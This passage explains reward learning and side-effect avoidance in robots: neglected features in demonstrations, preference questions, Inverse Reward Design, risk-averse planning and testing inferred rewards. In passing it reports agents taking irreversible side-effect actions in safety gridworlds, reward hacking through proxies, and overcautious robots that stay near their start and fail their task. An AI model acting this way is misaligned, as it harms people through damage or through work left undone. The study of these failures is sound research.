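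Suppose the person breaks the vase on seven of ten near-room trips, hears that the robot is unsure about vases, and then takes the detour on three new trips. With the step weight fixed at −0.5 and the unit Gaussian prior, pooling all 13 trips gives a vase weight of −0.55, so the robot still breaks the vase. If the learner sets the vase's attention level to zero in the first ten trips, the weight becomes −1.23 and the robot takes the detour. If the person had really been indifferent and had broken the vase on two of the three new trips, this second method would have given a weight of −0.07.

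But the full method also lowers the attention level for steps in the new trips. Setting that level to zero amounts to assuming that the person no longer minds walking farther, so avoiding the vase is weaker evidence that they care about it. The vase weight is then only −0.63, and the robot breaks the vase. When the robot will have to trade off a harm against its task, it seems better to keep the attention level for steps high and ask the person to walk as they normally would while keeping the vase in mind.

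Merker and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. Four features mattered: the distances to a laptop, a table and a person, and whether the cup was upright. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more on request. When the demonstrator had ignored one feature, asking about features the algorithm picked recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. The advantage remained when the demonstrator had ignored two features, though it varied depending on which two. Ignoring the distance to the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features were also good on that one.

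The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would do the task, or named the neglected feature, always correctly. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in normalised reward, where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed how it would do the task.

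The improvement depended on the reweighting. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When it reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The average distance from the named object barely changed, but people became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named. The demonstrations themselves didn't get much better, so the explanation may help mainly by identifying which demonstrations the learner should rely on for which feature.

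The wording caused some of the problem. People could take uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance or to stay as far away as possible. They did both, and the spread of distances in the laptop task was roughly double that in the unguided demonstrations. A count of broken vases is less ambiguous, because nobody is likely to take uncertainty about it as a request to break more.

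### Replacing demonstrations with questions

New demonstrations put the work back on someone who has already found it hard to attend to everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers have the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. Before the first question, they rebuild the prior in three parts:

- For features that the demonstrations covered well, they keep the mean and covariance of a Gaussian fitted to the posterior from those demonstrations.
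- For neglected features, they make the prior flat, so that only the answers determine the weight.
- For features judged irrelevant to the task, they centre the prior on zero and make it narrow.

The near room shows why discarding the old evidence about a neglected feature can help. Suppose the robot shows the 4-step route that breaks the vase and the 6-step detour, and the person always prefers the detour. At a vase weight of −1 the two routes are equally good, so each answer pushes the weight down with a gradient of 1/2. The unit Gaussian prior pulls it up with a gradient of 1, so it takes three answers to move the weight below −1. If the learner also keeps the evidence from the ten trips with seven breakages, the upward gradient grows by 2.3 and the learner needs seven answers.

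The robot chooses each question by its information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. The gain is high when the robot can't predict the answer but could predict it well if it knew the weights. Suppose vase weights of 0 and −3 are equally likely and the step weight is known. Asking the person to choose between two harmless routes gains nothing. Asking about the far room's 4-step and 10-step routes gains only 0.018 bits, because almost anyone would choose the short one. Asking about the near room's 4-step and 6-step routes gains 0.30 bits. As with environments, information gain is higher when the harmful route is tempting, but here the person can answer without breaking anything. Preferring the near room's detour favours −3 over 0 by 3.3 to 1, which is stronger evidence than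 the ten far-room trips provided.

The simulations used two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. The comparison method also chose questions by information gain, but started from the ordinary posterior. The rebuilt prior gave a reward 13.0 percent higher after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8 percent after four questions, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Changing the prior only for the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones.

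In another example, a robot arm carried a knife in a kitchen with a cat. When the demonstrations neglected the distance to the cat, the robot still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions from the ordinary posterior than it did with the rebuilt prior. The result for the stove was less clear, partly because the researchers measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge while the feature still recorded a comfortable distance.

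Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, with and without the rebuilt prior and with and without an explanation naming the neglected feature. The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. These participants reported much less physical effort than the people who gave new demonstrations in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly between the two groups.

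This is fairly good evidence that a robot that knows which feature was neglected can ask useful questions about it. However, the original demonstrations came from a simulated person who ignored exactly one feature, and the researchers told the learner which one. The study therefore didn't test whether the robot can find out what a real person has neglected.

### Wrong diagnoses and narrow explanations

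In the simulations, the algorithm sometimes misdiagnosed features. When it classed a well-covered feature as neglected, the rebuilt prior discarded good evidence, and the robot did worse until the answers to a few questions replaced that evidence. Classing a neglected feature as well covered is worse for side effects, because the learner remains confident in a misleading weight and is unlikely to ask about it. In the far room, for example, it would keep the weight of −0.27 that the uninformative trips produced.

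When a demonstrator had neglected one feature, the simulated runs with explanations improved quickly and then got worse as the questions continued. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the named feature grew.

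A person who follows an instruction to focus only on breakage will prefer an intact vase whether the detour takes two extra steps or 20, so their answers show that they dislike broken vases but not how many steps a vase is worth. *Asking Smarter Questions* proposes widening the person's attention as the neglected weight becomes clearer, but leaves open when and how quickly to do so. Some participants in the user study had the same concern, including one who wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. Participants overall had no significant preference for explanations.

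### Features that a language model calls irrelevant

Both methods use a language model to decide which features matter before the robot asks anything. The prompt tells the model to label a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to label it irrelevant if this is unclear. This default spares people questions about apples and forks, but it is risky when ignoring a feature could cause harm. A model will probably recognise that a knife shouldn't point at a cat, but it may not recognise that a magnetic gripper could erase the cassette tapes on a shelf, or that the household cares about them.

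In the demonstration method, a feature labelled irrelevant drops out before the variance test. In the question method, it gets a narrow prior around zero. The researchers ask the model ten times, and if a majority of the answers are "irrelevant", they set the precision of the prior to

λ = (share of answers saying "irrelevant") × (median precision of the well-covered features)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so a 6 to 4 vote still gives 60 percent of the maximum pull towards zero. In the near room, the learner needs more than 2λ answers favouring the detour before the robot takes it, where λ is the prior's precision. That means three answers with a unit Gaussian prior and 21 with a precision of 10. The robot is also unlikely to ask 21 questions, because a narrow prior makes the expected information gain small.

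In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested how often a language model omits relevant parts of a robot's state. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", the model marks which parts are relevant. It marked all the relevant parts when the instructions were clear and 91 percent when they were ambiguous. When a second model first used the demonstration to clarify the ambiguous instructions, the figure fell to 88 percent. Clarification reduced the number of irrelevant parts marked as relevant, but omissions are the more serious error when the concern is side effects.

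When the model made mistakes in marking parts as irrelevant, setting those parts to zero worked badly. Hwang and colleagues got better results by penalizing rewards that change when those parts change, since strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty. But the demonstrations contain no such evidence about a harm that the demonstrator never came near. An instruction about the laptop also leaves out everything the person didn't think to mention.

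A designer can keep most of the benefit by using the language model to suggest harms to ask about, but not to rule any out. For any feature that records a possible harm, "unclear" should lead to a question, and the prior should stay wide until someone answers it.

### Asking people which features matter

A person can also say directly which features matter. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a robot that asks people to compare two options and name the feature behind their choice. It learned better than a robot that asked only for comparisons, even when the answers about features were noisy.

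Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. In their main task, people compare two mushrooms, say which one has the better colour, shape and so on, and describe what mattered to their choice. The learner treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that comparison. It swaps the two mushrooms' values on that feature and adds the result as a new example with the same answer. In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this produced more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. Describing what mattered wasn't significantly more frustrating than a plain comparison, but people who rated every feature without a description found the task harder.

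The swap is unsafe when the feature the person doesn't mention is a harm. Suppose the robot shows a 4-step route that leaves the vase intact and a 6-step route that breaks it. The person chooses the first and explains that it is shorter, which is true and seems like enough of a reason. The learner then swaps the vase values and adds an example in which the person prefers a 4-step route that breaks the vase to a 6-step route that doesn't. This example is wrong because, under the person's own weights, the 4-step route is worth −5 and the 6-step route is worth −3. The learner should treat silence about a harm as evidence of indifference only if the person had to give something up to avoid the harm.

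People may also not know their own weights well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then report how much each of nine attributes had influenced their choices. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. For parents choosing schools in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the average correlation between importance ratings and fitted weights was only 0.39.

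Even someone with perfect self-knowledge of this kind could overlook the vase and correctly report that it had no influence on their route. The robot would still need to learn whether the vase matters to them now that they have noticed it.

Inferring inattention from behaviour alone is no more reliable, because weak concern can be mistaken for inattention, as Hess and colleagues described. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022), the estimated share of community health workers who ignored salary fell from 100 percent to zero once the model let the strength of the preference vary, although 68 percent still appeared to ignore workload. Merker and colleagues' method could make the same mistake, but the result would usually be only an unnecessary question.

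### Wording the question

In both robot studies, the experimenters told participants all the objectives in advance and repeated them before each condition. Peng and colleagues gave their participants the reward functions. Specifying the objectives makes it possible to score the learned rewards, but it prevents participants from being indifferent to a relevant feature or discovering a concern they had forgotten. With only 12 people each, the robot studies also provide weak evidence about how much people differ.

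The wording of the question could itself create a preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people to judge trajectories in a particular way changed which ones they preferred, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. Rewording the question also had an effect in some settings. A person who is told that the robot is uncertain about vases and is asked to focus on them may reasonably assume that the vases are supposed to matter.

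Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether an uncertain feature matters, and collecting demonstrations only if it does. This would be an improvement, provided that people find it easy to answer "no". The robot could say that the short route breaks a vase and ask whether the person minds. If they do, it can ask them to choose between the short route and one that saves the vase but takes two, six or ten extra steps. With the two-step detour, 24 answers provide as much information as the 24 trips in the earlier table, without the two or three broken vases. This assumes that people choose on a screen as they would in the room, which the designer can check with a few real trips past a cheap vase.

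## Planning while the weight on a harm is uncertain

Suppose a robot has to cross the near room before anyone can answer its question about the vase. It considers two vase weights equally likely, 0 and −1.8. If it plans with their average, −0.9, the 4-step route scores −2.9 and the 6-step detour scores −3, so it takes the shorter route and breaks the vase. If it plans for the worst case, the 4-step route scores −3.8, so it takes the detour.

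With a linear reward, the average value of a trajectory is E[w]·φ(ξ), so a robot that plans on the average acts as if it were certain of the average weights. This discards useful information. For example, the average weight is −0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.89 after ten unbroken vases in the far room, and −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.57 after seven breakages in ten near-room trips. If the robot first subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the weights become −1.16 and −0.59, so it takes the detour after the far-room trips and the short route after the near-room trips. If it subtracts two, the weights become −2.05 and −1.16, and it takes the detour in both cases.

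Like the fitted weight, this kind of caution depends on the feature's scale. With a unit Gaussian prior and a broken vase recorded as 0.1, even subtracting five standard deviations gives only about half the penalty needed to make the planner take the detour.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same idea to hand-written rewards. A designer typically writes a reward, watches how the robot behaves in a training environment, and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right. The final weights are good evidence of what the designer wants in that environment, but poor evidence about anything the environment didn't contain. On that basis, Inverse Reward Design (IRD) infers the true weights from the written ones.

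Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the true reward that such a robot earns there, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

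Here Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written instead.

Suppose the features include the number of lava squares crossed, but the training map has no lava. The count is zero whatever reward the robot plans with, so the lava weight multiplies zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z̃(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the lava weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior. Even if the designer wrote a lava weight of 0, the robot learns nothing from it, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour on that map.

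The vase example shows how this changes when the harm is possible in training. Suppose the designer can write a vase weight of either 0 or −3, with the step weight fixed at −0.5 and β = 1, and writes 0. In a room without a vase, this choice is no evidence about the true weight. In the far room, it favours a true weight of 0 over −3 by 1.05 to 1. In the near room, it does so by 2.6 to 1, since a designer who cared about the vase would probably have seen the robot break it and changed the weight.

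Z̃(w) is hard to compute because each alternative reward requires solving a new planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second replaces Z̃(w) with Z(w)^β, where Z(w) is the sum over trajectories from maximum entropy IRL. This turns IRD into ordinary IRL. The robot works out what it would do in training with the written reward, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and fits the weights to them. A reward tested only in the far room therefore has the same weakness as demonstrations recorded there.

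### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass where possible, and avoid lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that sampled weights from the IRD posterior and planned for the worst of them. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

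In the simplest version, each terrain had its own indicator, including lava. The literal robot drove through lava whenever the arbitrary lava weight made that worthwhile. The IRD robot had a wide posterior for this weight, so some of its samples penalized lava heavily, and it went around the lava.

The second version had no lava indicator. It had two sensors, each with separate indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors agreed everywhere on the training map, but on the test map one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. As with the vase and the rug, training determined only the sum of the two target weights. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for lava if that reward relied on the sensor that registered lava as a target. The IRD robot also considered rewards that relied on the other sensor, and worst-case planning sent it to a target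 that both sensors registered correctly.

The other two versions gave the robot 50-dimensional observations whose values followed a different random distribution for each terrain. The designer wanted +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava existed. In one of these versions, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 observations of each of the three known terrains. The IRD robot mostly avoided lava, much as it had with direct indicators. Lava differs from the known terrains in directions that hardly affected behaviour in training, so rewards that penalise those directions fit as well as the one the designer wrote.

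In the last version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the reward to the label. Every robot did worse with this encoding than with any other. The literal robot did badly because the classifier labelled each square separately, and one lava square mislabelled as a target was enough to attract it. For example, if each lava square had a 10 percent chance of this error, a map with ten lava squares would have a 65 percent chance of containing at least one false target.

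The IRD robot had a further difficulty because it was looking for rewards that are linear in the raw observations, while the behaviour it had to explain came from a reward on labels, which are a nonlinear function of those observations. The inference had to find a linear reward that roughly reproduced this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. The first task was much easier when the written reward was already linear in the observations. Side effects are a reason to let the robot plan with the measurements behind a label, because a robot that received only the labels could not be cautious about a lava square labelled "target". Every possible reward would give that square the same value as a real target.

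These experiments are good evidence that a robot can avoid a hazard its designer forgot, at least when the hazard looks unusual. However, the designers were simulated, and the robot computed exact plans in small grids.

### The choice of reference point

Worst-case planning depends on the zero point of the features, even though moving that point leaves the posterior unchanged. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from both gives the second action a value of 0 under every weight. The robot then picks the first action only if it is better under *every* weight in the posterior, because a single weight under which it is worse makes its worst case negative. Subtracting the first action's features instead would favour the first action in the same way.

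The near room shows how much this matters. Each row of the table subtracts the value of a different reference point from both routes, separately for vase weights of 0 and −1.8, and gives the lower of the two results:

| Reference point | 4-step route | 6-step detour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steps, no broken vase | −3.8 | −3.0 | Detour |
| 4 steps, no broken vase | −1.8 | −1.0 | Detour |
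| The detour | −0.8 | 0 | Detour |
| The 4-step route past the vase | 0 | −1.0 | Vase breaks |
| The best route for each weight | −0.8 | −1.0 | Vase breaks |
| log Z(w) | −1.26 | −1.35 | Vase breaks |

No vase breaks in the first three reference points, so they subtract the same amount under both weights and can't change the decision. The values of the last three depend on the vase weight, so a weight of −1.8 makes the reference point worse too and counts less against the short route. A designer who wants worst-case planning to protect the vase should therefore choose a reference point in which nothing breaks. The fifth row is the rule of minimising the worst loss, which Lazzati and Metelli use.

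Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points in Lavaland. The first gives the starting state a value of zero, which tends to keep the robot in place when it is very uncertain. In the near room, the robot would leave its starting point only if reaching the door were worth more than 3. The second is the average feature totals from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that seen in training. The third is log Z(w), which compares each trajectory with all the others available. The training totals worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two maps, since the robot could usually still find a trajectory like those in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

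In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell recalled that the first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely and that the cause took a long time to find. Adding a constant to all rewards has no effect in the model of the designer, so each sampled reward had an arbitrary constant. Suppose the sample with a vase weight of 0 has a constant of −5. The two routes are then worth −7 and −8 under that sample, which is less than either is worth under the other sample. The worst-case rule therefore compares only these two numbers and selects the short route. Averaging doesn't have this problem, because a constant changes the value of both routes equally. The solution was to choose a point at which all the sampled rewards are equal. Hadfield-Menell concluded more generally that a designer who wants a robot to act differently when it is uncertain has to specify how.

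Another choice is whether to take the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose the short route breaks a vase and then a lamp, and the robot knows that the person values exactly one of them at −1.8. The worst case for the whole route is −3.8. The step-by-step worst case is −5.6, as if the person valued both. The step-by-step version is too pessimistic here, but it worked much better in Lavaland, and this choice mattered more than the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it worked better because they had only a limited sample of rewards. Planning step by step needs at least one sample that gives a low reward to each type of terrain, and these can be different samples, while planning over the whole trajectory needs a single sample that gives a low reward to all of them.

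### Between the average and the worst case

A robot that always plans for the worst case may avoid a harmless patch of floor forever. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, compare a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum cleaner has much less to lose. Their method, BROIL, lets the designer choose how cautious to be by maximising

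λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · (average value in the worst cases)

The second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a 95 percent setting averages over the worst 5 percent of the posterior. In the near room with weights of 0 and −1.8, all of those cases have weight −1.8, so the 4-step route scores −2.9λ − 3.8(1 − λ), and the robot takes the detour unless λ is above 0.89. CVaR is less sensitive than worst-case planning to unlikely weights. If the vase weight has a one in a thousand chance of being −20 and is otherwise 0, the short route scores −22 in the worst case, but its CVaR is only −2.4.

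Brown and colleagues tested BROIL in a gridworld with white and red squares. The demonstration stayed on white squares and didn't cover a corner where the quickest way out crossed red ones. With λ = 0 and risk measured by total reward, the robot took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. When BROIL instead measured risk relative to the demonstrator's reward, the robot avoided red altogether. This second measure seems safer for preventing side effects when the demonstrator has avoided the harm. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous movements and unknown dynamics.

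A simpler approach subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with one square of unknown reward between the robot and its goal. The demonstration is consistent with either crossing the square or going around it. Under the average reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the robot goes around.

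Some methods subtract the variance instead. This can lead to a bad choice when one option is certainly harmful and another is uncertain. Suppose one route breaks a vase, which has a known weight of −3, and an equally long route crosses an unfamiliar floor, whose weight has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The variance is 4, so a robot that subtracts it in full scores the floor at −4 and prefers to break the vase. Variance also grows with the square of the reward's scale, so doubling all the weights would make the robot more cautious, even though the person's preferences between outcomes that are certain haven't changed.

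Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how several of these rules are related. They study reward models for training language models, but the formula applies to any uncertain reward R:

cautious value = −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)]

This approaches the average as τ becomes very large and the worst case as τ approaches 0. If R is Gaussian, this equals the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. In the near room, the robot takes the detour when τ is below about 4.0 (the Gaussian formula gives 4.05). At τ = 0.2, the Gaussian formula values the short route at −4.9, which is below the route's worst possible value of −3.8. Hahami and colleagues also stress that the variance helps only if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty. If the learner is confident in a wrong weight, all of these rules will use that weight.

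Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without a posterior. They assume only that the true reward has a given correlation with the designer's reward on the states that a reference policy visits. Their method considers every reward that has this correlation and a fixed average and variance under the reference policy. A feature that hardly varies on those states can have a very large weight without adding much to the variance. The method can therefore be most cautious about harms that the reference policy almost never causes, like the one in the far room.

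Liu and colleagues worry that such a broad set of rewards makes the robot too cautious, so they also tried a version limited to weighted sums of known features. In simulations that included traffic control and pandemic policy, both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps the robot close to the reference policy. When the test rewards used features missing from training, the general version lost little, but the version limited to known features lost much of its advantage. A short feature list lets the robot be cautious while giving up less performance, but only because the robot ignores harms that aren't on the list.

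One objection to all of these methods is that a rational agent should maximise expected reward. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put this to Hadfield-Menell, who replied that the Gaussian prior in IRD was chosen for convenience and that a realistic prior would allow for rare catastrophes. With such a prior, planning on the average weight can also be cautious. If there is a 10 percent chance that the vase weight is −20, and it is otherwise 0, the average is −2 and the robot takes the detour. Filan pointed out that the prior has to be lopsided, since equal chances of very good and very bad outcomes would cancel out. A designer can write such a prior for a harm that has its own feature, but risk-averse planning is more useful for hazards that have no feature of their own, like the lava in the 50-dimensional version.

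### The costs of caution

A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Caution also doesn't help if the robot can't represent the true reward. In their example, the reward has to be a weighted sum of the amounts of red and green in a square. Grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and a target is yellow, which is equal parts of both. If a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, the only weights that fit are −0.2 for green and 1.2 for red. The robot would then be certain that lava is better than the target, so no risk measure would keep it out of the lava.

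Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, found a milder form of excessive caution, "blindness to success", in which the robot avoids uncertainty so strongly that it fails to pursue its goal. In experiments on 12-by-12 gridworlds, heavily risk-averse robots stayed near their starting point. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 worked better than using a coefficient of 100 or planning for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. Drawing more samples makes the worst-case method more cautious, because a possibility with a 5 percent probability is missing from a set of 10 samples 60 percent of the time but almost always appears in a set of 100.

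### Asking about the reward

A robot that can ask questions may not have to stay cautious for long. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks the designer to choose between a few reward functions by comparing the behaviour each produces in the training environment. In the paper's example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The best option in training is a $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The assistant then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

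The question works because she has to compare two options that are not the best. Ordinary IRD learns only from the reward she finally settles on, and many different rewards lead to the same best flight. In simulations with 20 features, small random questions produced better behaviour in new environments than full IRD after as few as five answers, and questions chosen for their information gain did better still. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't learn a weight for a feature that is absent from training. If the training map has no lava, every reward in the question produces the same lava-free behaviour.

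The robot can avoid this limitation by choosing the environment as well. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes the environment from which it expects to learn most, and the designer revises the reward until it works there. He and Dragan tested this method on a simulated car merging into another lane. With simulated designers, it improved the reward faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. In a study with 14 robotics experts, it also led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road. Some of the proposed scenes exposed problems that the list of violations missed, such as a car narrowly avoiding a crash. He and Dragan warn that the method can fail if the environments available during development differ too much from those the robot will meet later. In the vase example, the available environments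 would have to include a layout like the near room.

Liampas combines questions with cautious planning. The robot groups the environments it meets into batches, asks the same question about every environment in a batch, and plans cautiously until the answers have settled the weights. With batches of five environments, it found the true reward after 30 belief updates. The single-environment method came close after about 50 but never found it exactly. When each batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 updates, and while it was still very uncertain, cautious planning roughly halved the variance of its reward. A simulation that knew the true reward gave all the answers, though. A person would have to answer separately for each environment, so five questions about a batch of five would require 25 answers.

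A robot that asks questions only to reduce its overall uncertainty might ask about features that would never change its route. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) instead directs questions to the states where the learned policy could lose the most reward. This method outperformed standard ways of choosing questions in gridworld, driving and table-setting tasks.

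The near room example shows when asking someone about the vase weight is better than always taking the detour. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0 or −1.8. A robot that always takes the detour gets −3 per trip. A robot that knows the weight takes the short route when it is 0 and the detour when it is −1.8, for an average of −2.5. A reliable answer therefore improves the average reward by 0.5 per trip, which is equivalent to saving one step. That hardly justifies interrupting someone for a single trip, but over 200 trips it saves 200 steps on average.

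The robot should take the detour until it gets an answer. The detour wastes at most two steps per trip, and the robot can stop taking it as soon as it learns that the person doesn't mind. If the robot plans on the average weight instead, there is an even chance that it will break the vase and then learn that it mattered. Caution lets the robot ask before it does harm that can't be undone. If it will repeat the task, asking also keeps it from making needless detours on every later trip.

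## Checking that an inferred reward respects side effects

Before a robot acts on an inferred reward, the designer should test the reward in a different room from the demonstrations. The reward fitted to the ten far-room trips predicts other far-room trips well, but a robot that plans with it breaks the vase in the near room. Four checks catch many faults of this kind: converting the weights into exchange rates, placing each harm on the robot's best route, refitting under other encodings and priors, and calculating the remaining risk from the posterior. The exchange rates are a sensible first check because they show which test rooms are worth building.

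### Exchange rates

Dividing the penalty for a broken vase by the penalty for something familiar gives a number that doesn't depend on the feature's unit or on how consistent the demonstrator was:

exchange rate = (reward lost when the vase breaks) / (reward lost per extra step)

The far-room fit gives an exchange rate of 0.27/0.5, or 0.54 steps per vase. In the near room, where the person avoided the vase on nine trips out of ten, maximum likelihood gives 3.07/0.5, or 6.1 steps per vase, close to the true value of 6. A robot breaks a vase whenever doing so saves more steps than the exchange rate, so if the detour takes two extra steps, the robot avoids the vase only under the near-room reward.

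Computing the rate from whole trajectories is safer than computing it from the weights. The designer compares two trajectories that differ only in whether the vase breaks, and divides the difference in reward by the penalty for one more step. This also works if two duplicate features share the vase penalty, or if the reward is a neural network with no separate weight for the vase. If the reward penalises every step spent with a broken vase, the designer should repeat the calculation for a vase that breaks early and one that breaks late.

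The rate should also be reported with an error bar. The near-room estimate has a standard error of about 1.05, which gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 10.3 steps per vase. At the lower end of that interval, saving a vase is barely worth the two-step detour.

Few people could object to a weight of −0.27 for breaking a vase, but most would notice a problem if told that, under the inferred reward, breaking a vase is only half as bad as taking a step. They still can't notice a harm that has no feature. An error in the step weight also changes the ratio of the two weights as much as an error in the vase weight does.

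### Test rooms with the harm on the best route

The obvious way to test a reward, letting a robot optimise it and watching what happens, can pass a bad reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and explains how it can fail. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward still ranks A first and puts C above B. The robot goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B. Similarly, in the far room, even a robot that gets a small reward for breaking vases takes the harmless 4-step route.

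The test rooms therefore have to be ones where the agent gains something by causing harm. Each room in the table has a 4-step route that breaks the vase and a longer route that doesn't. The loss is measured with the person's true weights.

| Extra steps to avoid the vase | Far-room reward (0.54 steps per vase) | Near-room reward (6.1 steps per vase) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Vase intact, no loss | Vase intact, no loss |
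| 1 | Vase breaks, loss of 2.5 | Vase intact, no loss |
| 2 | Vase breaks, loss of 2.0 | Vase intact, no loss |
| 5 | Vase breaks, loss of 0.5 | Vase intact, no loss |
| 8 | Vase breaks, no loss | Vase breaks, no loss |

The loss is largest when saving the vase would have taken few extra steps. A designer who tests only rooms with very long detours would find nothing wrong with the far-room reward, because the person would break the vase in those rooms too. The room with no extra steps is worth including because it can reveal a vase weight of exactly zero.

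*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a set of small test environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it doesn't. In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways, so that it can still be moved back. The visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step. The hidden performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) reports that when DeepMind tested two leading learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow DQN, both took irreversible actions. This was unsurprising, because neither agent had any mechanism for avoiding side effects,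 but it shows that the environment can detect the failure.

The designer can test an inferred reward with the same arrangement, counting broken vases without giving the learner the count. The count should stay separate from the task score. In the gridworld, an agent that stands still for the maximum of 100 steps scores −100, far below an agent that ruins the box and reaches the goal, so the combined score doesn't rank agents by safety alone. Averaging over rooms can also hide a harm. If one room in 100 resembles the near room, the far-room reward loses only 0.02 per trip on average. Keeping some rooms back until the end also helps, because a designer who adjusts the features until every test room looks fine has in effect trained on those rooms.

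The robot in these tests should learn its policy from scratch, because some IRL methods train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy can perform well even when the reward is bad. Gleave and colleagues found this with adversarial IRL in a simulated maze. The policies trained alongside two learned rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

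Leike and colleagues warn that each performance function fits one environment and may not work for other versions of the same problem. For example, a robot that passes a test with vases could still fail the same test with lamps.

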